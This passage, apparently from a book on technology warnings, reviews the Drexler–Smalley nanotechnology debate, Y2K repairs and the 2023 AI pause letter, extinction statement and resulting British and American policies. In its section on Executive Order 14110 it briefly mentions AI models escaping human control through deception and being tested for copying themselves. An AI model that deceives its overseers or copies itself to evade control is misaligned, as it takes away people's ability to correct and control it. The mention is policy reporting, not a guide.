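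Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, and the atoms inside them would stay attached to their neighbours as they do in any reaction. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already assemble molecules precisely without holding each atom separately. He accused Smalley of attacking a straw man, and warned that calming the public with false claims of impossibility would eventually bring a backlash against Smalley's colleagues.

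Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he thought this created a worse problem, because enzymes and ribosomes work in water. He argued that a machine that depended on them could make the materials found in living things but not steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, so it could hardly build a laser or a computer memory. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that worked without water, he would have to say what it was, because chemists had not found it in centuries. Smalley also asked how such a machine would replace damaged tools and correct its errors.

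In his second letter, Drexler denied that his system contained any enzymes. He described a desktop factory in which computer-controlled conveyors and mechanical arms bring molecules together. Holding molecules in place prevents most unwanted reactions because the wrong molecules never meet. If an arrangement still gives the wrong product, the engineer chooses different molecules or a different angle of approach. Drexler proposed handling errors and breakdowns with ordinary engineering methods, such as spare parts that take over when others fail.

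Smalley was not persuaded. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will produce a reaction, but usually the wrong one. Many atoms have to move in a coordinated way, and an arm that can move in only a few directions cannot guide them all. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably.

Drexler had the better argument about fingers, since his published designs did not use them. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong, because manufacturers already make semiconductors and carbon nanotubes from hot gases, as Drexler pointed out. In Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had heard of no scientist willing to endorse the claim. But Smalley's question about the list of reactions was good, and Drexler answered it with calculations and analogies. Neither man could point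 to an experiment that would settle the matter.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who had written essays beforehand on why they were "nanogeeks". Nearly half of the thirty best essays assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. The essays are a small sample from one school district, but they suggest that the idea of self-replicating nanobots had spread much further than the arguments about it.

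### What Congress enacted

Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). Congress had passed it in November, so the letters came too late to affect its text.

The Act instructs the President to run a national research programme. Among other things, the programme must ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns are considered as nanotechnology develops. These include its use to enhance human intelligence and "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". The programme must fund research on such concerns, build them into the work of its research centres and hold public discussions, for example through citizens' panels.

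Two further provisions ordered one-time studies from the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences. The first was to assess whether the responsible development of nanotechnology needed standards or guidelines. The law listed topics for it that are common in futurist writing: self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence and the development of AI. The second was to determine whether "molecular self-assembly" was technically feasible for making materials and devices. Drexler had wanted a study of molecular manufacturing, in which a machine puts each molecule in place. In self-assembly, molecules move around until they settle into a stable pattern, as water does when it freezes.

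Most of the Act concerns money and administration. It authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies over the fiscal years 2005 to 2008. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, or less than 1%, though other agencies could also pay for safety research. The Act did not ban any kind of experiment or require a licence for one, and it did not include the relinquishment Joy had proposed. The futurists' claims entered official language and helped to prompt a study, but they did not lead to any duties for researchers.

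### The official reviews

In Britain, controversy over nanotechnology led the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, to ask the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering for an independent study in June 2003. HM Government's *Response to the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering Report* (2005) says he wanted a basis for regulation that would address public concerns and still let the technology develop. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of big business, suspected that he wanted distinguished scientists to declare nanotechnology safe so that he could "park" the argument.

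The Royal Society's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for immediate research into the effects of nanoparticles on health and the environment, and for regulation of people's exposure to them. The concern, which does not involve robots, is that tests on larger pieces of a material may not show whether very small particles of it are safe. A material can behave differently at that size, as gold does when it turns red or purple. Some sunscreens already contained nanoparticles of titanium dioxide. Corporate Watch thought the report vindicated the campaigners, while a member of the working group, writing in Physics World, welcomed its common sense after a long run of scare stories and announced breakthroughs.

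Drexler revised his own scenario in June 2004, in a paper with Chris Phoenix, another advocate of molecular manufacturing. According to the press release, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), they argued that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines and can be inherently safe. For example, the factory that Drexler had described to Smalley could build another factory, so production could still keep doubling, but each factory would sit on a desk and depend on its owner for materials and instructions. Drexler still considered runaway replicators physically possible, but he no longer thought anyone needed to build anything like them, which leaves deliberate misuse as a danger. The press release also said that talk of goo had "long hampered rational public debate". Drexler was partly responsible for that harm, as the main source of the talk.

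The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) included the American study of self-assembly. Its committee answered the question in the Act easily, since manufacturers already use self-assembly for materials such as membranes and for simple devices such as medical sensors. But self-assembly cannot correct errors, which is a basic weakness when making complicated products. If a product has 10,000 parts and each has a one in a thousand chance of going in wrongly, the chance of a perfect product is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000.

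The committee also chose to consider Drexler's broader proposal. It found that his arguments used accepted science but that experiments had not demonstrated many of the key ideas. Researchers had used the tip of a scanning microscope to carry out a simple reaction step by step, which was encouraging but far from industrial production. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of such systems, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It compared the work with Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which was achieved about half a century later, and with current studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing* presented the report favourably, but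 the committee supported neither Smalley's claim of impossibility nor Drexler's confidence.

The argument from replication has since returned in writing about AI. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that algae are already solar-powered factories that can double in number within a day. This shows that tiny self-copying machines are possible in principle, but it does not answer Smalley's objection. Algae are made of proteins and water, and he doubted only that such machines could build things out of anything else.

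A year after the Council's report, *Nanotechnology* (2007), a paper from Congress's Joint Economic Committee, discussed the singularity by name. The paper, issued by Representative Jim Saxton, the committee's senior Republican, borrowed a four-stage forecast from Mihail Roco, a former leader of federal nanotechnology policy. The stages ran from passive materials such as stain-resistant coatings to molecular devices in 2015–2020. The paper added a fifth stage, "The Singularity (2020 and beyond)", and cited Kurzweil, though his own date was 2045. The paper's introduction also mentions a transformation around the middle of the century.

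The paper justified this stage by claiming that every exponential curve eventually reaches a point where its growth rate is almost infinite. This is wrong, because a quantity that doubles every year will still be doubling every year a century later and will never reach infinity. A quantity can reach infinity only if its doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in models of an intelligence explosion where returns to research stay high enough. The paper did attribute the forecast of a singularity to "some observers", and it warned that daily life would change more slowly than science.

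The Joint Economic Committee evidently found the exciting predictions easier to accept than the frightening ones. *Congressional Paper Supports NNI* (Technology Law Source, 2007) reports that the committee's study dismissed grey goo and strongly supported the NNI. *Joint Economic Committee of Congress Releases a New Study on Nanotechnology* (Bergeson, 2007) describes the study as extremely positive on balance.

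### Did the prophecy change the rules?

Fear of grey goo had little direct effect on regulation. No major government stopped research because of it, and the main American law increased spending. Regulation also cannot explain why grey goo never appeared, since nobody has built the assemblers it requires. Joy's timetable was therefore a false alarm, but Drexler's conditional warning has not been tested.

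Critics have a stronger case when they say that the fear distorted the discussion. People argued about imaginary robots while companies were putting nanoparticles into sunscreen, and few of those arguing knew enough to tell a serious danger from fiction. Regulators with limited time could easily have spent it on the wrong subject, but it is harder to find any who did. The British study began within months of the prince's remarks and directed attention to nanoparticles, so the commotion may have brought forward work on a more ordinary hazard. However, the ETC Group was already pressing for action on nanomaterials, and ministers might have ordered the study without any talk of grey goo.

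It is uncertain for the same reason whether the fear delayed rules on nanoparticles. Five years after the British report, Responsible Nano Forum's *5 years on* (2009) introduced 28 contributions on the report's legacy and the work that remained. The unfinished work is weak evidence that the futurists were to blame, because regulators also lacked basic data on toxicity and manufacturers had their own reasons to resist new rules.

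The clearest effect was on Drexler's own subject, molecular manufacturing. Once it became associated with the end of the world, advocates of the wider field had reason to keep away from it, and Congress asked the National Research Council about something else. As a result, no national programme in 2003 supported the experiments that might have shown whether Smalley or Drexler was right, and the Council was still recommending them three years later. The lack of a programme did little harm if assemblers are impossible, but if they are possible, it delayed both the benefits that Drexler promised and any serious preparation for the dangers.

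The Act's clause on artificial intelligence that exceeds human capacity outlasted the argument and was still in the U.S. Code (2018). Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* notes that the Act's authorisations for the agencies ended with fiscal year 2008, but that many of its other provisions have no expiry date. The AI clause requires the nanotechnology programme only to ensure that people consider the subject.

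## The Year 2000 computer bug: a warning with a date

The Year 2000 bug, or Y2K, was a fault in computers that banks, hospitals and governments already used, and anyone could look for it by setting a computer's clock forward. Nobody could test the warnings about grey goo, because the self-replicating machines they described did not exist. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on Y2K repairs before 1 January 2000. Very little went wrong that day, and people still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger had always been small.

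### How the fault worked

Early programmers stored years as two digits, so 1967 became 67. The habit came from punch cards, which held only about eighty characters, and it lasted because computer memory was expensive. Programmers also assumed that someone would replace their programs long before 2000.

A payroll program that uses two-digit years works out a child's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, it calculated 99 − 95 = 4 in 1999 and 00 − 95 = −95 in 2000. A program that ignored the minus sign made the child 95 years old. This happened at Berlin's German Opera, where the software then denied parents a family subsidy, according to *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a computer scientist who had led Deloitte's international Y2K business. The lecture also mentions a video shop in New York State that billed a customer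 $91,250 for a hundred-year film rental. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 p.m. news from New Year's Eve because its software sorted 99 as later than 00.

Programmers could store all four digits of the year, which meant changing every program and database that exchanged dates. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept two digits but read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Either way, the hard part was finding the dates. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer, said in an oral history for Columbia Engineering that a bank might have more than 50,000 programs, each feeding its results to others. Owners of lifts, factories and power stations also had to worry about embedded systems, the small computers inside equipment, which might keep track of the date.

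### Engineers and prophets

The engineers claimed that many systems would fail or give wrong answers unless someone repaired them. De Jager made the claim famous in 1993 with an article in *Computerworld*, which the magazine titled "Doomsday 2000". He wanted people to test their systems, and he became calmer as they did. When a newspaper asked in mid-1999 to photograph him with his survival supplies, he said he had none. He spent New Year's Eve on a flight across the Atlantic.

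The popular prophecy was that failures would spread from one system to another until society collapsed. Some of its believers, such as the Christian fundamentalist writer Gary North, gave it a religious meaning, and others hoped for a simpler way of life afterwards. The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks these prophets mattered even though few policymakers listened to them. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he explains that the prophets' presence let people who wanted to check and repair everything present themselves as the sensible centre and dismiss anyone who wanted to do less as an extremist on the other side.

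Officials tried to distinguish the real problem from predictions of catastrophe. In March 1999 a US Senate committee called talk of the death of civilisation "greatly exaggerated" but the problem itself "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions* (1999). Still, the distinction was not clear. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) opens with a June 1998 remark by the committee's chairman, Robert Bennett, that he did not know whether to expect a bump in the road or a major worldwide recession. Archives of IT recalls that the research firm Forrester forecast serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations.

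### Spending, laws and cooperation

Organisations never agreed on how to count the cost. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), gathered these estimates:

| Source of estimate | United States | World |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | $100 billion | – |
| International Data Corporation, a market research firm | $134 billion | $320 billion |
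| Gartner, a technology consultancy | $150–225 billion | – |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | – | $500 billion |

Thomas gives a range of $300–500 billion for worldwide spending on the bug and admits that the evidence for it is poor. The totals also include the cost of new equipment that owners would have bought a few years later anyway.

Fear of lawsuits was slowing the work, because a company that described its product's readiness might have to defend the statement in court. In October 1998 Congress passed the *Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act*, which protected statements made in good faith. Anyone suing over a false statement generally had to prove that the company knew it was false, meant to mislead or was reckless about its accuracy. The law also let competitors cooperate on repairs without breaching antitrust rules.

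The *Y2K Act* of July 1999 covered lawsuits over Year 2000 computer failures. Outside contract disputes, a defendant would normally pay only for its own share of the damage. The act capped punitive damages against businesses with fewer than fifty full-time employees at $250,000 or three times the compensation, whichever was lower. These limits did not apply to personal injury claims.

Neither law required anyone to repair a computer. Much of the pressure to make repairs came from auditors, who by 1997 were telling companies that they could not approve accounts without evidence that essential systems would keep working.

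About 120 countries sent delegates to a United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's programme, later guessed that half the delegates weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999, and by then nearly all had begun serious national programmes. The World Bank funded a small coordinating body, the International Y2K Cooperation Center. In its final report (2000), the Center attributed the countries' cooperation to a threat they all shared and a deadline nobody could move.

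### What failed

No country suffered a serious national breakdown of power, banking or telephones, but there were hundreds of smaller failures. A fault at a bank caused a one-day delay in $50 million of payments from Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. A court computer system in Bari, Italy, erased its data for 1999. About 900 families in South Korea lost their heating. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours.

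One of the most serious cases was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. A laboratory program used by nine British hospitals had miscalculated pregnant women's dates of birth since January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong test results, and some at high risk were told they needed no further tests.

The full number of failures is unknown. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had reported problems in many of them. Bennett thought people had been too embarrassed to speak up, according to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*. Embarrassment could explain why minor failures such as billing errors went unreported, but it could hardly have hidden a failure as large as a national power cut.

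### Why a quiet New Year proves little

In *The last word on Y2K*, Arthur (2000) tells a fable about a German town that hires rat preventers just before the year 1000. No rats appear, and the city fathers complain that they paid a lot of money for nothing.

The fable illustrates the preparedness paradox, a problem of inference. The New Year should have been quiet if the danger was real and the repairs worked, but also if the danger was exaggerated. Suppose the chance of a quiet day was 90% in the first case and 99% in the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, multiplies the odds on a real danger by the ratio of these chances, 0.90 / 0.99, or about 0.91. Someone who began by putting the probability of a real danger at 50% would end at about 48%, so the quiet New Year would hardly have changed her mind.

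She would learn more from a place that made no repairs. Suppose a quiet day there had a 30% chance if the danger was real and a 95% chance if it was exaggerated. The ratio is now about 0.32, so a quiet day would lower her estimate of the chance that the danger was real from 50% to 24%. These percentages are invented, but the same method works for any warning that people act on. The method is to find cases where the two explanations predict different results.

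### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin's case rests largely on places that had prepared little. Italy's official Y2K committee first met in February 1999. That November a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries around the New Year, and the American and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some unprepared countries. Nothing serious happened in Italy, or in the many small businesses and schools that had done little. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired faults as they appeared, an approach called "fix on failure", and kept thorough advance repairs for critical systems.

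Quiggin also argues from timing. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new dates early. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Critical systems had no reported failures in 1999, so the same ratio implied none in 2000. This is good evidence about accounting software, but weaker evidence about equipment that uses only the current date, which would not encounter the year 2000 until midnight on 31 December. Quiggin had published his doubts by September 1999, so he was not relying on hindsight.

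Defenders of the repairs reply that Italy was not really an untreated case. According to figures Thomas quotes from the international centre, Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999. That is about $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The number of telephone lines is a rough measure of how much technology a country had. Late starters also got more for their money. In 1996 the estimated cost of repairing business software was $1 to $2 per line of code, but automatic tools later cut it to a few cents. Suppliers had already corrected many products, and early starters had found out which equipment was safe to ignore.

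Quiggin answers that if it was so cheap to wait and copy others, Australia should have waited too. This argument doesn't quite hold for the world as a whole, since somebody had to develop the tools, but it holds much better for an ordinary office in a rich country. The spending gap was also sometimes enormous. On the International Y2K Cooperation Center's index, which adjusts for the number of automated systems, Sweden spent $318 and Bulgaria $2. The only Bulgarian failure on the Senate committee's list was that some internet servers were unavailable shortly after midnight.

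### Faults found during repair

The danger was real, because the people checking systems found many faults. The British army's Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. When a Swedish utility set the clocks in its reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, the reactor shut down. Chrysler tried the same test at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. About 10% of Visa's card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

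These examples establish that the fault was real, but they come mostly from people who worked on the repairs and remember the striking cases, so a count is more useful. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 10% used dates. Of those 83, 4%, or about three, had a problem. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2–3% of embedded chips in general to fail, but by the last months of 1999 test results pointed to 0.001%. Fear of social collapse depended heavily on those chips, and the earlier forecast of their failure rate was two to three thousand times too high.

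Finding a fault also does not show how much harm it would have done. The Swedish reactor shut down, as a reactor should when its computers malfunction. Chrysler might have lost a day or two of production. Quiggin argues that engineers design dangerous equipment to fail safely, and that businesses cope with computer errors all the time.

Programmers commenting on *Y2K*, a blog post Quiggin wrote 25 years after the event, objected that failures are harder to fix when many happen at once. One had worked on software for medical laboratories, where samples spoil and a backlog grows by the hour. Quiggin accepted that advance repair had made sense for such systems, but he complained that experts had urged the same effort on everyone. The office where he served on the board, for example, had to consider whether its microwave ovens were ready for 2000.

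On the evidence, advance repair was right for banks, laboratories, card networks and weapons, although the predictions of collapse were wrong. Checking equipment that had no clock was a waste, and Thomas says that some suppliers refused to certify such equipment so that customers would have to replace it. Nobody knows how much of the money was wasted, because governments never properly evaluated the work. Australia's official report, for example, was only 17 pages long, for a programme that had cost an estimated A$12 billion.

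Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentive to avoid blame. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little if all went well, and might be fired or lose a lawsuit if it did not. Repairing everything was safer for her, because she could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Thomas admits that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell products and some because they thought it necessary to get attention. Whether such exaggeration is ever justified depends partly on how much harm false alarms do.

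### Y2K in the argument about AI

In October 2026, a column on ITWeb, a South African technology news site, used Y2K to criticize claims about superintelligence. It argued that predictions of a computer apocalypse had made a fixable engineering problem seem beyond human control, and that dramatic stories about AI similarly draw attention away from the people who could prevent failures. The column acknowledged that the date fault had required substantial repairs and testing.

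People who warn about AI start from that concession and say that the New Year was quiet because programmers took a warning seriously, and that the public then mocked them for it. Thomas, who was not writing about AI, thinks it completely wrong to cite Y2K as a reason to ignore expert warnings. Y2K involved both a sound warning and a false prophecy, so each side can cite the one it remembers.

The comparison with AI is weak in three respects. The cause of the date fault was known, and Chrysler could see its effects in 1997 by setting a clock forward to 2000. Nobody can run an equivalent test to see what a more capable successor to an AI model will do. Y2K also had a fixed date, which made predictions of disaster easy to refute on 1 January 2000, whereas dated AI forecasts differ from one another and forecasters revise them.

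The last difference is that engineers agreed on how to fix the Y2K bug. In January 1997 the British standards body published four short rules for handling dates, and a company could test its software against them. Researchers have no comparable test for showing that a superintelligent system is safe, which undermines any assurance that AI's dangers will be as manageable as Y2K. But people who predict human extinction from AI also have no demonstration like the one engineers in the 1990s could give of the bug to any sceptic with a spare computer.

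## AI extinction statements of 2023 and the policies that followed

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council. It explained the idea of an intelligence explosion but concluded that long-term worries about superintelligent machines "should have little impact on current policy". In March and May 2023, two groups of scientists and executives published statements about the dangers of advanced AI. Later that year, the British prime minister quoted a warning of human extinction in a speech and founded a public body to test AI models.

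The Council, which coordinates science policy across American government departments, expected general AI to be at least decades away. It recalled that Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, which took forty. It also thought that, whether or not the fears were justified, the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" for the time being: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on later ones. President Barack Obama was equally relaxed. In an interview quoted by the World Economic Forum (2016), he said most people were worrying about losing their jobs to a machine rather than about the singularity.

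The Council's second argument works for modest measures such as research funding, but not for measures such as halting AI training, which thousands of people called for in 2023. A halt would be an expensive mistake if the fears are baseless, but might be essential if they are not.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, its most capable model at the time. The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the companies could not arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts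 would use the time to write shared safety rules. The letter also asked for lasting measures, including new regulators, independent audits, legal liability for harm and the tracking of large computing clusters.

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Elon Musk. The institute's list of prominent signatories did not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Most signatories were asking other people to stop their work, whereas the biologists who called for a pause in 1974 could stop their own experiments.

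Two things weakened the letter's credibility. Someone shared it on social media before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had not signed, as the Future of Life Institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Then in July, before the proposed six-month pause would have ended, Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Both gave people an excuse to ignore the argument for a pause, although neither affects that argument.

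The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a much shorter statement on 30 May. Its single sentence said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. No leader of Meta signed. This time the organisers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

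The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to show how many experts shared those concerns. *Statement on AI Extinction*, which announced the release, says the organisers hoped to move the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of political opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

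The one-sentence statement contains no date, probability, explanation of how extinction would happen, or specific policy proposal. This made it easy for people who disagreed about almost everything else to sign, but it also made the statement impossible to check. It is good evidence that many experts were worried, but it adds little to the evidence that they were right. Its comparison with nuclear war could easily lead readers to assume that the two dangers were equally well established. *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (Los Angeles Times, 2023), published the same day, asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy. The executives who signed it had not promised to change anything their companies were doing.

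### What reached the Senate

The best-known congressional hearing on AI took place on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old remark in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare.

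Other senators also focused on familiar problems. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release from Senator Josh Hawley's office, gives his main concerns as elections and company liability. In July the subcommittee heard from Amodei, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had all signed the extinction statement. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, reports that he asked them about immediate threats to elections. The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2023), includes a newspaper article, which Hawley submitted, about the toll on workers who clean up ChatGPT's output.

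Blumenthal wanted to use the July hearing "to write real, enforceable laws", the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported in *US Senate subcommittee explores AI risks, legislative solutions*. The hearings drew attention to the warnings but did not produce a federal law. Three years later, members of Congress were still proposing bills that would require companies to have certain models evaluated before release.

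### Sunak, Bletchley and the safety institutes

The clearest evidence of the extinction statement's influence comes from Britain, where the prime minister quoted it in full in a speech on 26 October (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). Sunak called the loss of human control over AI one of "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were warning of such risks.

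Sunak was careful about the odds of extinction, but this did little to improve his press coverage. The Spectator Australia, in *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), suggested "Dr Doom" as a nickname for him. Computer Weekly, in *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, reported experts' complaints that he was still giving too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms AI was already causing.

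Sunak responded by building expertise inside government. He had already put £100 million into a taskforce, and he now announced an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for everything from bias to the most extreme risks. He would not "rush to regulate", because he did not see how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The institute would test leading companies' models before release, but only with the companies' agreement. *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* (Bracknell News) reported that he expected binding requirements to become necessary later.

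A week after the speech, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed on a declaration. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and to unintended problems of control, and it also calls privacy, fairness and bias mitigation critically important. It does not contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", or mention a pause. The signatories promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ.

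The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST later reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Like the British institute, the American one depended on the companies' cooperation.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Boak and O'Brien asked officials what had prompted the order (*Biden signing new AI order*, 2023). Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, mentioned fake images of the president and his dog, and software that could clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Reed added that he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI that sinks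 a submarine, which gave the president "plenty more to worry about". Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to address real-world harms. None of the officials mentioned either open statement.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with similar concerns about fraud, discrimination, disinformation, the displacement of workers and national security. The safety movement's fears appear later, in a definition that gives three examples of abilities that would make a large AI model dangerous: helping amateurs make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

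Companies developing such models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests, including any tests of whether a model could copy itself. Until officials settled on a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At full capacity, a cluster of that size would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

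These were binding duties, which the order based on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War. But a company that reported a dangerous model could go on training it. The main British and American measures of 2023 can be set beside what the pause letter had asked for:

| Demand in the pause letter | British and American measures in 2023 |
|---|---|
| A six-month pause, imposed by governments if necessary | None |
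| New regulators dedicated to AI | Two institutes that could test models but not forbid them |
| Tracking of powerful models and large computing clusters | Compulsory reporting in the United States |
| Independent audits and certification | Voluntary testing, and American work on guidance for audits |
| Watermarks to identify AI-generated material | An American order to write guidance |

The resemblance does not prove that the letter was responsible. Officials had also seen ChatGPT, and several of the proposals were older than the letter. Sunak's speech shows the influence of the extinction statement in Britain. There is less evidence in the United States, although Biden did describe an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". Both governments took the measures that burdened companies least. No government imposed the pause, and none of the leading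 companies adopted it.

### Was superintelligence a sound basis for policy?

While these policies were taking shape, O'Shaughnessy (2023) published a careful criticism, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. He was a visiting fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, and had a technical background in machine learning. He accepted that nobody could prove or disprove that superintelligence would arrive, but argued that the urgency about it rested on doubtful assumptions.

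One assumption was that AI would keep improving as companies used more data and computing power. O'Shaughnessy replied that machine learning had seen many short-lived trends, that good training text might run out and that investors might tire of the cost. The trend has lasted longer than his objections suggested. AI systems can now complete research tasks that take an expert hours or days, while in 2023 they could manage only much shorter ones. He had said only that continued progress wasn't guaranteed, which is still true, but it would have been a mistake for a government to plan in 2023 for progress to stall.

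He also doubted that systems that reproduce statistical patterns could ever match the full breadth of human intelligence. These systems made up basic facts and handled unfamiliar events poorly, and many computer scientists expected reliable systems to need fundamental breakthroughs. Later progress has weakened this objection but has not removed it, because a system can do many difficult tasks and still lack some ability that superintelligence would require.

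Even if O'Shaughnessy was right that the evidence was inconclusive, it does not follow that governments should wait. He compared the problem to predicting whether China will invade Taiwan, and governments spend heavily on preparing for that without knowing the answer. Sunak similarly replied that a small chance of losing control of AI could justify action because the consequences would be so serious. This is a good argument for testing models, which imposes little burden. It is a weaker argument for a moratorium, because the more burdensome a measure is, the more it matters whether the chance is one in ten or one in a million, and the statements of 2023 included no estimate of it.

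O'Shaughnessy also worried that a focus on superintelligence could do damage even if people meant well. It might justify expensive policies, such as harsher restrictions on selling computer chips to China, or licences that small companies could not afford. It might also turn AI into a national security issue, which officials would discuss in places like the National Security Council, where civil rights groups have no seat. Finally, it might draw attention away from harms that were already happening.

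### The distraction argument

The third worry became the most common objection to the extinction statement. Critics argued that officials have limited time and political capital, so work on a hypothetical catastrophe leaves less for discrimination, copyright or fraud. O'Shaughnessy's best example was the voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from AI companies that summer. The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they placed few requirements on the products the companies were selling. Altman had similarly told the Senate that his proposed licensing scheme was not meant for existing models.

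The essay *AGI Hype* later set out why this might suit the industry. It considers four cases, depending on whether AGI arrives and whether policymakers have prepared for AGI or for ordinary AI. If they write rules for AGI and it never arrives, companies can sell profitable products under loose regulation. The essay calls the effect on industry "unclear" in both cases where AGI arrives, so its conclusion depends heavily on AGI not arriving. It also assumes that governments would adopt rules for advanced AI instead of other rules. A commenter objected that the industry's incentive to predict AGI has no bearing on whether AGI is close. The author accepted this, and asked only that governments base their policies on research from the whole field rather than on the word of AI companies.

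Supporters of the extinction statement denied that anyone had to choose between addressing extinction risk and addressing other harms from AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted governments to deal with misinformation and misuse as well as threats to human existence. Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser quoted in Popular Science's *Here's what to know about President Biden's sweeping AI executive order*, compared AI policy to a decathlon, in which competitors can't skip events.

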